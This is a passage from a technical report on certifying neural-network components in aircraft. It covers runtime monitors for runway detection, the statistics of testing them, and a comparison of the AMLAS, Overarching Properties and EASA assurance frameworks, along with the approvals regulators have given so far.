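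A monitor might instead use the network's own confidence, but this must be calibrated. For example, about 70% of the outputs given 70% confidence should be correct. Modern networks are often not calibrated. Developers can rescale the confidence values using validation data, but this does not ensure that they stay calibrated in new conditions. In the FAA and Daedalean study, the network's uncertainty estimates were least reliable on runways missing from its training data.

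The main objection to monitors is that they may have to generalise as well as the network does. For example, a monitor may need to be able to find the right runway to recognise that a runway detector has picked the wrong strip of tarmac. Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor has to be that complex, engineers could probably get a more reliable system by putting the same effort into the main function. They add that even a perfect monitor only reveals failures and does not make the function work. AVSI, an aerospace industry research body, planned to ask when such monitors cannot work as part of its project on certifying machine learning.

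Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the network fails on one approach in 1,000, and the developer wants a monitor that catches 90% of these failures, leaving one uncaught failure in 10,000 approaches. To show that catch rate with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 29 failures out of 29. Collecting 29 failures from ordinary flights would take about 29,000 approaches. Testing the combined system directly against the limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, so the monitor barely reduces the testing needed.

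Some monitors do not need this kind of statistical evidence, because their task is much simpler than the network's. Software could use satellite navigation to compare the detected runway with the position in an airport database, and reject any detection more than 100 metres away. Engineers can trace that code to a requirement, and they know how satellite navigation fails. The check would have rejected the river that Daedalean's system briefly tracked as a runway. But it would not detect an error of 10 metres, and it would not work if someone jammed the satellite signal, which is when the pilot would most need the camera.

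A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake, although Cima and colleagues point out that standing still on an active runway is not always safe. An aircraft on approach can climb away if the pilot has enough warning. In the runway-alignment system, Paul and colleagues grade both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic. An input filter that blocks an unfamiliar image from one camera prevents a wrong output, but if it blocks the images from all three cameras, the aircraft has no steering data just after touchdown.

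The objection therefore holds for monitors that have to interpret the same images as the network, but it is too strong for simple checks against an independent source. Cima and colleagues treat the out-of-distribution detector as part of the learned system and want it to undergo the same kind of statistical analysis as the rest of that system. They would assign the network, tracker and detector together a relatively high assurance level and would not lower it because of a monitor around them, though they leave room for future work on giving credit for such a monitor.

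### Frameworks for the whole argument

An applicant has to combine the test results, failure grades and monitors in one argument. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York provide templates for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. Its six stages cover the system's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer fills in a standard pattern of claims and attaches evidence. The requirements on the network come from the hazards of the whole system, so the developer must justify the choice of metric from the start. Under AMLAS, the development team does not have access to the verification data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee writing the joint industry standard for aviation drew on AMLAS.

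The Overarching Properties are more general. An international working group created them, as Daw, Beecher and colleagues, in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, explain, and NASA, the FAA and industry have been evaluating them as a way to streamline certification. A product is suitable for an aircraft if it has three properties:

- **Intent:** the intended behaviour, as the developers have defined it, is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
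- **Correctness:** the product does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a study by GE for the FAA, works out what these mean for neural networks. In its example, two networks estimate the age and remaining charge of a flight recorder's backup battery. Generalisation enters mainly through one premise under Correctness, that the final test data appropriately represent the foreseeable conditions. The study points out that passing those tests does not guarantee safety, since harmful examples in the training data could have effects that the tests miss.

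The battery example shows how much the argument depends on that one premise. The network that estimates ageing trained on three batteries, and GE plotted its predictions for a fourth. The fourth battery supplied many measurements, but only one independent test on an unfamiliar battery. One battery may be enough for a function at the low criticality level D, but the three properties do not determine this on their own.

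Innocuity is hard to show for a network because nobody can identify the weights that the requirements do not need. GE's indirect argument is that if engineers have identified every failure that could have an unacceptable effect, and requirements deal with each one, then no part of the network can cause such an effect. The argument is valid, but it depends on a complete list of failures, and the 2026 study acknowledges that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems. The study also allows requirements on other components to deal with a failure, because a network cannot always detect its own wrong answer to an ordinary image. It prescribes no method for producing the evidence, and it leaves open how to measure a network's failure probability and test whether data are representative.

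| Framework | Evidence of generalisation | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Results on data the developers have not seen, against performance and robustness requirements | The developer justifies a threshold and the reviewer judges it |
| Overarching Properties, in GE's version | Results on test data that stand in for foreseeable conditions | The applicant proposes it in a plan suited to the criticality |
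| EASA's learning assurance | A generalisation bound, plus test results for the trained and the installed model | EASA and the applicant settle it for each project, within a cap on criticality |

None of them gives an error rate or an amount of data that would be enough for every system. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), by NASA researchers, surveys useful evidence, including the properties of the requirements, the data, the trained model and its installed version. It postpones the question of how much evidence each level of criticality needs.

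The frameworks are compatible because they deal with different parts of the problem. EASA is the most specific about what to measure, AMLAS is better at linking the measurements to hazards, and the Overarching Properties make it easiest to give credit for protection elsewhere in the aircraft. An applicant could use the test results EASA asks for as evidence in either of the other two arguments. All three would still depend on someone's judgement that the test data represent real operation, which is their weakest premise.

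### What authorities have accepted so far

The clearest documented agreement is between the FAA and Collins on the cruising-altitude network. The FAA approved an issue paper covering several of its technical standard orders, which set minimum requirements for particular types of equipment. The approval settles how Collins will show compliance but does not establish that a finished product has passed.

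EASA has applied the objectives in its concept paper to certification projects from several manufacturers and suppliers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for specific fields, while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, likewise treats safety-critical roles as a future step for AI in commercial aviation.

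The Overarching Properties have a weaker record for neural networks. GE's battery monitor and runway-alignment system are research examples, and both reports state that they are not FAA policy. AMLAS is university guidance with no formal status at either aviation authority, although an applicant may use its structure. If the first approvals go to functions like the Collins network, they will show that an authority can accept the argument where correct answers are easy to obtain and errors do little harm. The runway detector meets neither condition, so its developer would still have to negotiate how much evidence is enough.
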